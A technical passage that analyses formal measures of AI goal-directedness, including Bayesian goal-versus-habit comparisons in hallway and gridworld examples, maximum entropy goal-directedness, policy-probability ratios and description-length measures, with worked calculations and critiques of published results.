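Orseau and colleagues propose that an observer who doesn't want to choose the devices by hand can include every computable device, giving each a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits in its shortest program on some reference computer. This is Solomonoff's algorithmic probability. The mixture predicts almost as well as the best program in it. If a 100-bit program describes the system, the mixture's total log-probability is never more than 100 × 0.69 = 69 nats below that program's, however long the observation lasts.

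The same property limits how much evidence there can be for an agent. One of the programs is an interpreter that reads a goal's description, plans how to reach the goal and acts on the plan. Combining this interpreter with a goal's description produces a device that behaves exactly like an agent with that goal. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the agent mixture's lead in log evidence can never exceed about 350 nats, even after a million well-chosen actions.

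A goal can also reproduce a device's behavior. Orseau and colleagues let utility functions depend on the whole history, so for any deterministic device there is a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the latest action is the one the device would have taken. An agent with that utility function behaves like the device, and the goal's description is only slightly longer than the device's. If one mixture covers all computable devices and the other covers all computable goals, each contains close copies of most of the other's members, so comparing them measures little more than the overhead of translating between devices and goals.

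*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) says that work on telling agents from non-agents assumes the two classes are already well defined. More broadly, it questions whether they can be distinguished this way even in principle. The same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Orseau and colleagues would accept part of this, since their paper calls its definition of agency relative and its probabilities subjective. But their test is informative only if the observer restricts both the class of agents and the class of non-agents.

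Orseau and colleagues restrict devices with the speed prior, which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. The interpreter then gets a large penalty, because planning takes a lot of computation. But the agent mixture has no penalty for planning time, since the observer solves for the Q-values and penalises only the description of the goal. They point out that everything may then look like an agent, because a goal that imitates a device avoids the device's running-time penalty. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which changes a goal's prior weight from 2^(−length) to 2^(−2 × length).

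The paper gives no argument for doubling the penalty per bit rather than multiplying it by 1.5 or 3. The doubled penalty also applies to genuine goals, not only to those that merely imitate a device. In the four-room example, the first robot's ten rounds provide enough evidence to support a seven-bit goal under the ordinary penalty, but only a three-bit goal under the doubled one.

The effect of the doubled penalty also depends on whether the observer rescales the goals' weights to add up to 1. If each of the four rooms has a two-bit name, the doubled penalty gives each goal a weight of 1/16, and the weights add up to 1/4. If she rescales them, each weight returns to 1/4 and the doubling has no effect. If she does not, she divides the evidence for a goal by four, which is the same as dividing its prior odds by four.

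### Six paths through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues' experiments use neither the speed prior nor the doubled penalty. The experimenter moves a triangle up, down, left or right through a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons at fixed positions, and the calculation is then used to choose between the two explanations. The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of 1/4 and a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon.

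A device in this world responds to two facts: what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and which way the triangle last moved. This gives 24 contexts. The observer treats each as a separate small habit with unknown action probabilities, and makes all sets of probabilities equally likely in advance. If a context occurred n times and the triangle took the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that context contributes

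3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

to the evidence, and the contributions multiply. In a context that hasn't occurred before, every action has probability 1/4. After the triangle has taken the same action n times there, the probability that it does so again is (n + 1)/(n + 4). The device mixture therefore loses probability each time it meets a new context, but predicts well once a regular pattern has repeated a few times.

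The table shows minus the log-probability of each path in nats, so lower numbers are better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.47 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.85 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.46 |
| Switching between two balloons | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.18 |
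| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.47 |

The slow route takes 66 steps where 36 would be enough, but the agent explanation still scores better than the device mixture. Guessing among four equally likely moves at each step would score 66 ln 4 = 91.50. The device mixture does better than that because the path has some regularity, but the goal accounts for more of it. The triangle running in circles took 25 steps, so guessing would score 34.66, and the four goals score worse than that.

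The path that switches goals needs an extra assumption. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. A model with a single fixed goal must treat much of this path as error. It scores 92.14, so the device explanation would win by 27.7 nats. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change its mind. After step t, the observer keeps a fraction t/(t + 1) of the current weights on the goals and resets the remaining 1/(t + 1) to their starting values. If the agent never switches, this costs at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.6 over 100 steps, because ½ × ⅔ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1). Here it gains 62 nats and reverses the verdict. (The switching prior did not combine well with the closed-form average over ε, so for this path they averaged over 50 fixed values of ε.)

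For the wall-following path, the paper gives 17.24 as minus the log of the posterior probability of "agent". With equal prior odds, this should be almost exactly the difference between the two scores, which is 25.46, so either the posterior or one of the scores is a misprint. The device explanation is more probable whichever number is wrong. For the circling path, the paper gives 19.40, close to the 19.47 that the scores imply.

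The random path exposes a more serious problem. The test gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but it leaves out the uniform model, which scores 100 ln 4 = 138.63, better than either explanation. If the observer gives all three models equal prior weight, the uniform model gets a probability of about 0.95. Orseau and colleagues remark that random behaviour is hard to explain in either way, and the high scores reflect this, but the posterior does not. Model comparison ranks only the models that the researcher considered, a limitation that *Ten simple rules* calls the elephant in the room.

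The device's lead on this path is also slightly too large. The paper lists how often the triangle took each action in each context, and the counts add up to 99. Putting them into the formula above gives exactly 141.64, so the device score leaves out one step, presumably the first, which has no previous move as context. Guessing that step would add 1.39 nats to the device score. If the agent score covers all 100 steps, this lowers the probability of "device" from 0.92 to 0.75.

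Apart from the random path, these results show that the method agrees with intuition about paths the experimenter designed to look purposeful or mechanical. There is no independent fact about what the triangle was trying to do. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

### Three explanations of ten rounds

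In the hallway there is a single context, so the device model is the earlier habit model with a flat prior on the door probabilities. Its evidence for the first robot's choices is 3! × 8! × 1! × 1! × 0!/13! = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the goal model averaged over ε and 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the uniform model. With equal prior weights, the three explanations have these probabilities:

| Tally | Goal | Device | Uniform |
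|---|---|---|---|
| (8,1,1,0) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| (3,3,2,2) | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The first robot almost certainly didn't choose at random, but ten rounds give little evidence about whether it had a goal or a habit. If the goal explanation had been compared only with the uniform model, its probability would have been 0.98.

If the observer leaves out the uniform model, as Orseau and colleagues do, the near-random robot has a goal with probability 0.70. The goal model predicts these choices badly, but the device model predicts them worse because it spreads its prior over every possible set of door probabilities, including very lopsided ones. In the gridworld, leaving out the uniform model favoured the device model instead. With only these two models, the test can classify noise as either a goal or a device, depending on which model puts less of its prior on hypotheses that fit the noise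 badly.

The result also depends on how the observer divides the prior. Equal weights on the three models give "no goal" a prior of 2/3. If the observer instead gives "goal" half the weight and splits the rest equally between device and uniform, the posterior probability of "goal" rises from 0.59 to 0.74 for the first robot and from 0.23 to 0.37 for the other. Keeping equal weights but adding more goal-free models would lower the posterior probability of "goal" further, even if the new models all predicted badly. The Bayes factor between any two of the models does not depend on these weights.

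*Ten simple rules* also describes a model of another habit, people's tendency to repeat their recent choices whatever the result. A simple version for the hallway picks the first room at random, then repeats the previous choice with an unknown probability r and otherwise moves to one of the other three rooms, with all values of r equally likely. Suppose the first robot went to C, then to B, and then to A eight times. The repetition model's evidence is then 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the goal model's, and the goal's probability falls from 0.59 to 0.33. If the visits to B and C came in the middle of the record, each between visits to A, the repetition model's evidence would be only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The order of the choices can therefore change the score, even though it doesn't affect the goal model's evidence.

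Such rivals can also win when they shouldn't. *Ten simple rules* gives an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner does a task where the good option sometimes becomes the bad one. A repetition model fits the learner's data better than a rule that stays after a reward and switches after a failure. It fits well only because the learner tends to repeat its choices. The repetition model ignores rewards and, when run, cannot reproduce the learner's reversals. Comparing the winning model's simulated behaviour with the original behaviour would reveal the mistake.

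A system may also have both a goal and a habit. The same guide simulated learners that preferred one side, and found that including this preference in the model gave much better estimates of how consistently they pursued reward. For a robot with a goal and a slightly bent wheel, the sensible comparison is between a model with only the wheel's effect and a model with both that effect and the goal.

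### Moving the rooms

Watching the robot for longer in the same hallway does not settle whether it has a goal or a habit. After 100 rounds with the tally (80,10,10,0), the device model's evidence is 43 times the goal model's, and "goal" has a probability of only 0.02. A reward for a single room makes the other three equally attractive, so it cannot explain why the robot entered B and C ten times each but never D. A habit can explain this. A separate reward for each room could too, but in one hallway those rewards make the same predictions as a habit.

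Psychologists have the same problem when they study animals and people. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and the agent wants that result when choosing. A habit instead links a stimulus directly to a response. Psychologists can therefore tell the two apart by changing what an action leads to and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

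Suppose the experimenter reverses the order of the rooms, so that A moves from the first door to the last. In ten more rounds the first robot again enters the rooms 8, 1, 1 and 0 times. As with the second hallway earlier, one reward covers both layouts, while the device model has to learn a habit for each. The evidences for the twenty rounds are

- goal: 3.03 × 10⁻⁸
- device: 1.51 × 10⁻⁹
- uniform: 9.1 × 10⁻¹³

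With equal priors, the probability of "goal" rises from 0.59 to 0.95. After a third layout with the same pattern, it would be 0.997. Each new layout adds nearly 3 nats to the log-odds of the goal over the habit, whereas ninety more rounds in the old hallway reduced them.

The test can also provide evidence for a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* criticises the common practice of calling an action a habit when changing its outcome doesn't affect it, because this treats a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. A device model makes its own predictions, so the observer doesn't have to rely on a missing effect. If the robot had kept using the same doors after the rooms moved, going through the first door eight times in each layout, the probability of "goal" would have been below 0.001 and that of "device" above 0.998.

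This reasoning depends on which facts the device can respond to. The table compares three device models on the twenty rounds in which the robot followed room A to its new door. The last column gives the probability of the goal explanation when it is compared with that device and the uniform model.

| Device model | Evidence | Probability of "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| One habit about door positions, kept in both layouts | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.9999 |
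| A separate habit for each layout | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 |
| One habit about signs that move with the rooms | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.61 |

In the last row, each room has a coloured sign on its door, and the robot responds to colours. A robot that usually goes through the red door will still go to room A when the room and its red sign move, so the new layout gives almost no evidence against this device. The experimenter could separate the two explanations by leaving the signs in place when the rooms move, or by building a layout where the way to A starts with a step away from it. Orseau and colleagues' devices could not react to a distant balloon, because their input was only the next cell and the last move, so they were weak alternatives to the goal explanation for a path that leads across the grid to a balloon.

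A device model is also a weak comparison if its contexts are too detailed. If each grid position were a separate context, every step of a path that never revisited a position would be in a new context, and the model would predict no better than guessing. For a fair comparison, the contexts should be features that a simple mechanism in the system could plausibly detect.

The change must also put the goal and the habit in conflict. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* trained people on a sequence of actions and then gave them trials that required a goal-directed response. The learned action was the best one on some of these trials but not on others. Only the trials where it was not the best can show which explanation predicts better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* similarly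 uses controlled changes to the environment to test whether an agent's goal-directed behaviour generalises.

Changes to the thing the agent wants are harder to include in the calculation. If the experimenter empties room A and the robot stops going there, a psychologist would count this as a sign that the robot has a goal. But a model with a fixed reward for being in A predicts that the visits will continue, so the robot's score would drop. The observer can avoid this by including the room's contents in the state, which requires knowing, or guessing, that the robot wants them.

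### Which goals belong on the list

The list of goals also affects the comparison. Orseau and colleagues chose their four goals by hand, and their method offers no practical way to search for others. If an observer of the first robot had listed only rooms B, C and D, the robot's probability of having a goal would be 0.02, and its probability of being a device would be 0.96. A result of "device" therefore means only that none of the listed goals predicts well. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, behavioural measures and attempts to find goals in a system's internal states both assume that goals can be listed.

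The short list of goals probably did no harm for the wall-following path. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, a goal not on the list. But a reward for not bumping into walls leaves all four moves tied for best in open space, so it barely predicts which way the triangle will go. A rule for turning at walls predicts nearly every step.

A longer list of goals includes some made to fit the behaviour, such as a reward for taking exactly the observed path. An ordinary description-length prior already cancels the advantage these goals have over random choice in explaining the behaviour, so the observer does not need the doubled penalty for that.

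A trivial goal, such as a constant reward, does not automatically win on a long list just because it allows every behaviour. A noisy agent with a constant reward chooses at random, so this goal makes the first robot's choices exactly as probable as blind guessing does, whereas the reward in A makes them 235 times more probable. Nearly trivial goals do little better than guessing. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere except for a penalty in room D makes the choices only 1.6 times more probable than guessing does, once the observer averages over ε.

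The constant reward can still distort the result, because it makes the uniform model count as a goal explanation. If Orseau and colleagues had added it to their four balloons as a fifth equally likely goal, with tied actions sharing the full probability, the agent mixture would have predicted the triangle's random path better than the device mixture, and the triangle would have been classed as an agent with probability 0.8. The observer should exclude the constant reward from the list of goals and include the uniform model as a separate alternative in the comparison.

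## Which quantity to report as the degree of goal-directedness

Even after the observer has fixed the list of goals and the rival explanations, she can summarise the calculation in several ways, which can rank the same robots differently. The posterior over rewards, the standard output of Bayesian IRL, cannot be the score on its own because it adds up to 1 even for an aimless robot. Unless another model is named, the calculations below use the single-room rewards averaged over the robot's reliability p, with every p from 0 to 1 equally likely.

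### A concentrated posterior is not a sign of a goal

The shape of the posterior might help, since a purposeful robot should produce a sharp peak and an aimless one should not. The two robots do behave this way, as the posterior gives room A a probability of 0.989 for the tally (8,1,1,0) but only 0.265 for (3,3,2,2).

With a long record and a fixed β, the posterior can strongly favor one goal even when the choices are random. Suppose a robot chooses among four rooms at random for 1,000 rounds and visits them (260, 250, 245, 245) times, an ordinary result for random choice. With β = 1, each extra visit to a room multiplies its posterior odds by e, so room A's lead of ten visits over B gives it a posterior probability of 0.99995. But the log Bayes factor for the same record is −98.8 nats, so the uniform model predicts the choices far better than any of the goals does. The posterior shows only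 that A fits the record less badly than the other goals. Averaging over p instead of fixing β lowers A's probability to 0.30, so the peak came from the assumption about reliability.

A posterior can also be spread out when the robot clearly has a goal. Suppose the observer splits each goal into two versions that predict the same choices, such as "this cheese in room A" and "any cheese in room A", and divides the goal's prior weight equally between them. The highest posterior probability for the first robot then falls from 0.989 to 0.495, but the evidence doesn't change.

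### What the evidence rewards and what it subtracts

The evidence and the posterior are closely related, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Rearranging the rule for any reward R with a non-zero posterior gives

log P(D) = log P(D | R) − log [P(R | D) / P(R)].

The left side is the same for every R, so averaging both sides over the posterior leaves it unchanged:

log P(D) = Σ P(R | D) log P(D | R) − Σ P(R | D) log [P(R | D) / P(R)].

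The first sum is the average log-likelihood under the posterior, which measures how well the goals that remain plausible given the data predict the choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is 0 if the observer has learned nothing from the data about which goal the robot has, and it grows as the posterior moves away from the prior.

For the first robot, the average log-likelihood is −8.46, compared with −13.86 for random choice, a gain of 5.40 nats. The divergence is 1.32 nats, close to the maximum of log 4 = 1.39 that it would reach if the posterior were certain of a room. Subtracting the divergence from the gain leaves the score of 4.1 nats. Because the divergence measures how concentrated the posterior is, an observer who reported concentration as the degree of goal-directedness would be counting a penalty in the robot's favor.

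Her uncertainty about p carries a penalty of the same kind, which the likelihoods above already include. If she treats p as part of the explanation alongside the room, the average gain rises to 6.16 nats and the divergence to 2.07. Of this divergence, 1.32 nats come from learning which room the robot prefers and 0.75 from learning how reliable it is. The best single combination, a reward in A with p = 0.8, gains 6.66 nats with nothing subtracted.

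### Confidence that there is a goal, and strength of pursuit

The log Bayes factor grows with the number of decisions. If the first robot keeps up the same proportions, its score is 4.1 nats after 10 rounds, 62.9 after 100 and 661 after 1,000, although its habits and preferences have not changed. The score per round is 0.41, 0.63 and 0.66 nats, approaching 0.67. With equal prior odds for the goal and uniform models, the posterior probability of a goal is 0.983 after 10 rounds. After 100 it differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁷, so further observation can no longer usefully change it.

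The table compares four records. The last column gives the best-fitting single-room reward's gain over random choice, divided by the number of rounds.

| Tally | Most probable room | Divergence | Log Bayes factor | Probability of a goal | Best-fit gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8,1,1,0) | 0.989 | 1.32 | 4.1 | 0.983 | 0.666 |
| (80,10,10,0) | 1.000 | 1.39 | 62.9 | 1.000 | 0.666 |
| (3000,2334,2333,2333) | 1.000 | 1.39 | 58.2 | 1.000 | 0.006 |
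| (3,3,2,2) | 0.265 | 0.002 | −1.1 | 0.26 | 0.007 |

The robot in the third row enters room A only 30% of the time. After 10,000 rounds, the evidence that it prefers A is nearly as strong as the evidence after 100 rounds for a robot that enters A 80% of the time. The log Bayes factor and the probability that the robot has a goal both measure confidence that it favours something, and enough data can make us almost certain of even a very weak preference. The gain per round measures how strongly the robot's choices follow the preference. But the gain per round alone does not distinguish the third robot from the near-random one in the last row, whose apparent preference arose by chance in only ten rounds.

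An observer can avoid this confusion by reporting the log Bayes factor, the gain per decision and the number of decisions together. If she can report only one, the log Bayes factor is better for deciding whether to treat a system as having a goal at all, and the gain per decision is better for comparing two systems that both clearly have goals.

Dividing by the number of decisions makes less sense when the alternative explanation is a habit. In a single hallway, the device model's long-run gain over random choice for the first robot is 0.75 nats per round, compared with 0.67 for a single-room reward. The evidence for a goal over a habit grows only when the rooms move, by nearly 3 nats each time in the earlier calculation, so the gain per new arrangement is the more useful rate.

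### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure behind the mouse's 0.19 nats, is the most developed version of the best-fit gain. MacDermott and colleagues define it for a policy π and a known utility function U, which plays the role of the reward. For each attainable level of expected utility they take the most random policy that reaches it, as in the maximum causal entropy rule. This gives a set of model agents that pursue U with every degree of competence, from the best possible to the worst. The score is the gain of whichever model agent predicts π best:

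MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [Σ (log π′(a | s) − log(1/n))],

where π′ ranges over the model agents, the sum runs over the decisions in one episode, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and E_π is the average over the episodes that π produces.

In an MDP there is one model agent for each value of β, so finding the best one means fitting β. For the mouse, which reaches the cheese with probability p, the best-fitting model agent also reaches it with probability p, and the score is

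log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This gives 0 at p = 0.5, 0.19 at p = 0.8, 0.37 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 1. Raising reliability from 0.9 to 1 adds almost as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

Multiplying U by a non-zero number or adding a constant to it does not change the set of model agents, so the score stays the same. The score is never negative, because the uniform policy is always in the set. Its maximum is the sum of log n over the decisions, which it reaches when π is the only optimal policy for U or the only worst one.

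The score adds up over the decisions in an episode, so, as MacDermott and colleagues note, a larger problem gives more opportunity to see evidence. The score does not grow with the number of episodes observed. Each round in the hallway is an episode with one decision, so the first robot's score with respect to a reward in A is 0.67 however long the record is. A robot that made twenty decisions per episode could score far higher. Comparing scores across environments requires correcting for this, for example by dividing by the ceiling, which gives 0.48 for the first robot and 0.28 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time.

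Even this correction depends on how the observer counts options. If she describes the first robot's choice as "A or not A" and treats the two as equally likely for a random chooser, the robot's score falls from 0.67 to 0.19, the same as the mouse's. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that describing the decisions and outcomes more coarsely or finely can change the result.

Two policies that earn the same expected utility from the same starting conditions have the same known-utility MEG. For a single decision, the log-probability of an action under a model agent is β times the action's utility, minus the log of a normaliser. Averaging over π replaces the action's utility with the policy's expected utility and leaves the normaliser term unchanged. Longer episodes give the same form, because the soft values of the intermediate states cancel when summed. For a reward in A, a robot with the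 tally (8,0,0,2) scores the same as one with (8,1,1,0). A robot that enters B one time in four and D three times in four does not score zero for a reward in A, because it earns less than random choice does.

The measure therefore reflects how hard it would be to earn that much, or that little, by acting randomly. This differs from how hard the system is trying, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, measured separately. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a score above 1 means that the researchers misjudged the capabilities. Suppose the first robot has a faulty door sensor and could not enter A more than eight times in ten however hard it tried. It would score 1 on this scale, but its MEG would still be less than half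 of the ceiling.

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise behavioural measures for confusing being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, so the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes. Like the mouse in the maze without cheese, this mouse scores zero whatever it does, unless the observer chooses a utility that also depends on something the mouse can affect, such as how quickly it arrives.

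### When the utility function is unknown

If the observer does not know what the system might want, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class may contain every utility function over some chosen variables, such as the room the robot ends in. For a single binary outcome like getting the cheese, scale invariance leaves only three utility functions, in which the system wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

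The choice of variables can push the score to either extreme. A mouse that always finds the cheese, which is on each side half the time, scores 0.69 if the variable is whether it got the cheese. It scores 0 if the variable is which side it ended up on, because a fixed preference for either side doesn't help predict its moves. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the variables include the system's own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

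They prevent this kind of overfitting by choosing variables other than the actions, and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. In a single hallway, leaving out the actions does not help, because if each room's reward can be set freely, some set of rewards will match any habit. The score then equals log 4 minus the entropy of the robot's choices, so it measures only how regular those choices are.

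Reversing the order of the rooms in a second layout lets the score distinguish a goal from a habit again. Suppose two robots each spend ten rounds in each layout. A robot that follows room A, with a tally of (8,1,1,0) by room in both layouts, scores 0.75 nats per round. A robot that keeps using the same doors, and so visits A and D eight times each across the two layouts, scores 0.19, because a single utility over rooms has to fit its choices in both. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early choice takes them to different parts of an environment. They suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones.

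They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as the score for the final one. This is because any utility over final outcomes can be converted into a utility over intermediate ones by averaging over what each leads to. If the first robot goes to room A because there is usually cheese there, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards the room as towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the observer need not look far into the future to find evidence of goal-directedness. But it also means that maximising over utilities can never give the more distant goal the higher score, whereas averaging over them can, because a larger class of utilities can have lower evidence, as the four free rewards did compared with single-room rewards.

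### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid of squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1. For the unknown-utility version, they represented a utility function over squares with a small neural network and adjusted it to raise the score.

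One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of the optimal policy at each size. The scores are in nats per episode, and those for unknown utility are averages over several runs.

| Squares in the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score falls by about half as the goal region grows, although it rises slightly at the last step. More policies do well when the region is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares describes the behaviour just as well and is harder to satisfy by chance.

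This difference affects what "degree" means. All four policies are optimal, so in the ordinary sense of effort they pursue their goals equally well. The known-utility score instead ranks them by how demanding the goal is. The unknown-utility score avoids this, but it attributes to the agent a narrower goal than the one it was optimising.

In the top row, the neural network scores 34.3, below the true utility function's 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, its best score must be at least 37.8, so the search fell short of the best fit by at least 3.5 nats on average. MacDermott and colleagues say that their algorithm may stop at a local maximum and in general gives only a lower bound.

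In the other experiment, the policy took random actions at an increasing rate, ε. The known-utility score was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and below 0.01 from ε = 0.7. The unknown-utility score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. Scores should fall as the policy becomes more random, but the first drop in the known-utility score is striking, from 37.8 for an optimal policy under the true reward to 2.4 at ε = 0.1. Random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, which probably accounts for much of this drop, since known-utility MEG depends only on how much reward the policy earns.

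At ε = 0.1, some other utility function explains the policy nearly 24 nats better than the reward the policy was built to pursue. The ε-greedy policy does not follow the soft-optimal rule, and the fitted utility can compensate for the mismatch. A high unknown-utility score is therefore weak evidence that the observer has found the system's goal.

### Maximising instead of averaging

MEG uses the best utility function and the best β, whereas the evidence averages over all of them. In the long run, MEG can still be read as evidence for a goal over random choice. For the first robot, the log Bayes factor per round rises towards 0.67, which is its MEG with respect to a reward in A. Averaging lowers the log evidence by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its share of the total shrinks to zero, provided the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the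 best fit.

The maximised and averaged scores differ greatly when the record is short. If all four rewards are free to vary, the near-random robot's tally of (3,3,2,2) over ten rounds has a maximised score of +0.20 nats and an averaged score of −1.93. The averaged score for the single-room model is −1.07. The maximised score would count as slight evidence for a goal, while both averages would count as evidence against one.

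When an observer has a set of episodes instead of the policy itself, MacDermott and colleagues suggest replacing the expectation with an average over the episodes, which they call an unbiased estimate. It is unbiased for any fixed β, but choosing the β that fits the sample best biases it upward, because that β also fits some of the noise. A robot that chooses at random has a true MEG of zero for a reward in A, but the estimate from ten rounds totals 0.56 nats on average, or 0.056 per round. When the record is long, the total excess is roughly half a nat for each fitted parameter, so the excess per episode becomes negligible with enough data. If the observer fits a neural network's parameters to only a few episodes, the excess could be most of the score.

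With maximising, the observer does not have to choose a prior for β or a width for the rewards, but she gives up the possibility of evidence against a goal. This is reasonable if she has access to the policy itself and a short list of utilities fixed in advance, but the averaged score is much safer when she has ten observed choices and a flexible class of rewards.

### Ratios of policy probabilities

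Xu and Rivera use a ratio that resembles a Bayes factor but applies to a complete policy instead of a record of choices. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they imagine two ways of generating a policy. One draws a sparse reward function, with random values on a few states or transitions and zero elsewhere, and then finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it. The other picks an action at random for every state. The score is

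G(π) = P(π | sparse reward sampling) / P(π | random policy sampling).

A value of 1 is neutral, and a high value means the policy is optimal for an unusually large share of sparse rewards. "Degree" here means how typical the policy is of goal pursuit, so a policy that single-mindedly pursues an unusual goal could score lower than one that is optimal for many ordinary goals.

In the original hallway, every policy that always picks the same door scores exactly 1, because a random reward is equally likely to favour each room. The ratio can distinguish between policies when there are two hallways with the same rooms in different orders. If each room has its own random reward, an optimal robot goes to the same room from both hallways. Four of the 16 ways to assign a door to each hallway do this. Each of these four policies has probability 1/4 under reward sampling and 1/16 under random sampling,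 which gives a ratio of 4, or 1.39 nats. The other 12 policies have a ratio of 0.

Computing the ratio directly would require going through all possible rewards, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to predict which method generated a policy. If the classifier gives probability c to reward sampling and the training set contains equal numbers of both kinds, the ratio is c/(1 − c). They generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states and four actions, and solved half of them. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever, which random policies did more often. The classifier could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, so this test is stronger evidence that the ratio detects optimality than it is for the use of sparsity.

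The probability c can saturate, as described above, coming so close to 0 or 1 that the ratio becomes numerically unreliable. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes splitting the ratio into steps, comparing sparse rewards with dense rewards and dense rewards with random policies, and multiplying the results. In MDPs with random transitions, the ratio has the opposite problem and can hardly distinguish anything. Across 10,000 random rewards, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, about as often as if policies had been sampled at random from the roughly one million possible ones.

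### Counting the bits a goal explains

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), replaces probabilities with description lengths. Write K for the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a policy π, a utility function U and a universal machine M that determines the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, the measure is

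g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that earn at least as much expected utility as π does under those beliefs. A policy scores highly if it is good at something that is short to state but that no short policy could do as well.

As under a description-length prior, choosing a utility function that simply rewards whatever π does will not raise g. For a computable policy, g is at most about K(π), so Kosoy can interpret it as "how many of the bits needed to describe" the policy contribute to its agency. The first robot would score close to zero however reliable it is, because "go through door A" is about as short as "be in room A". Kosoy's measure therefore captures how difficult a task is rather than how consistently an agent pursues it.

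It may also score real planners too low, for the same reason that a 500-bit interpreter capped the evidence for an agent over all computable devices. If an agent plans the way the interpreter does, its goal and the interpreter together describe a policy that does equally well, so the agent's score cannot exceed about 500 bits. A later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that some very agentic programs may score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. Kosoy has also described a version that penalises running time and memory. Exhaustive planning is then heavily penalised, so a policy that achieves the same result with less computation can score higher.

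## Computing the evidence

The log Bayes factor and the probability of a goal both depend on the evidence for the goal model. Computing it takes a few lines of arithmetic for the four rooms, but a large MDP has too many rewards to enumerate. Standard Bayesian IRL software returns only a sample of rewards from the posterior, so the observer needs a further calculation to get the evidence.

### Why PolicyWalk leaves the evidence out

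PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It takes a random walk through the possible rewards and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability.

1. Pick a random reward vector R, with one entry per state, from a grid of points a distance δ apart.
2. Find the optimal policy π for R by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's Q-values and switching to better actions.
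3. Pick a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random and compute the Q-values of π under R̃.
4. If some action now beats the one π recommends, update π by a few more rounds of policy iteration.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}, and otherwise stay at R.
6. Return to step 3.

The Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, so most steps take little computation. The evidence, P(D), cancels in step 5 because it divides both the numerator and the denominator. For the first robot with β = 1, moving from a reward in B to a reward in A multiplies the posterior by e⁷, or about 1,100. This ratio would be the same if every likelihood were a thousand times smaller, so the pattern of visits gives no information about the overall size of the likelihoods.

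Averaging the likelihood over the rewards that the walk visits overestimates the evidence, because those rewards come from the posterior and already fit the data. For the first robot, with single-room rewards and a flat prior on p, this average is about 560 times the uniform model's evidence, while the correct factor is 59.

### Going through every goal

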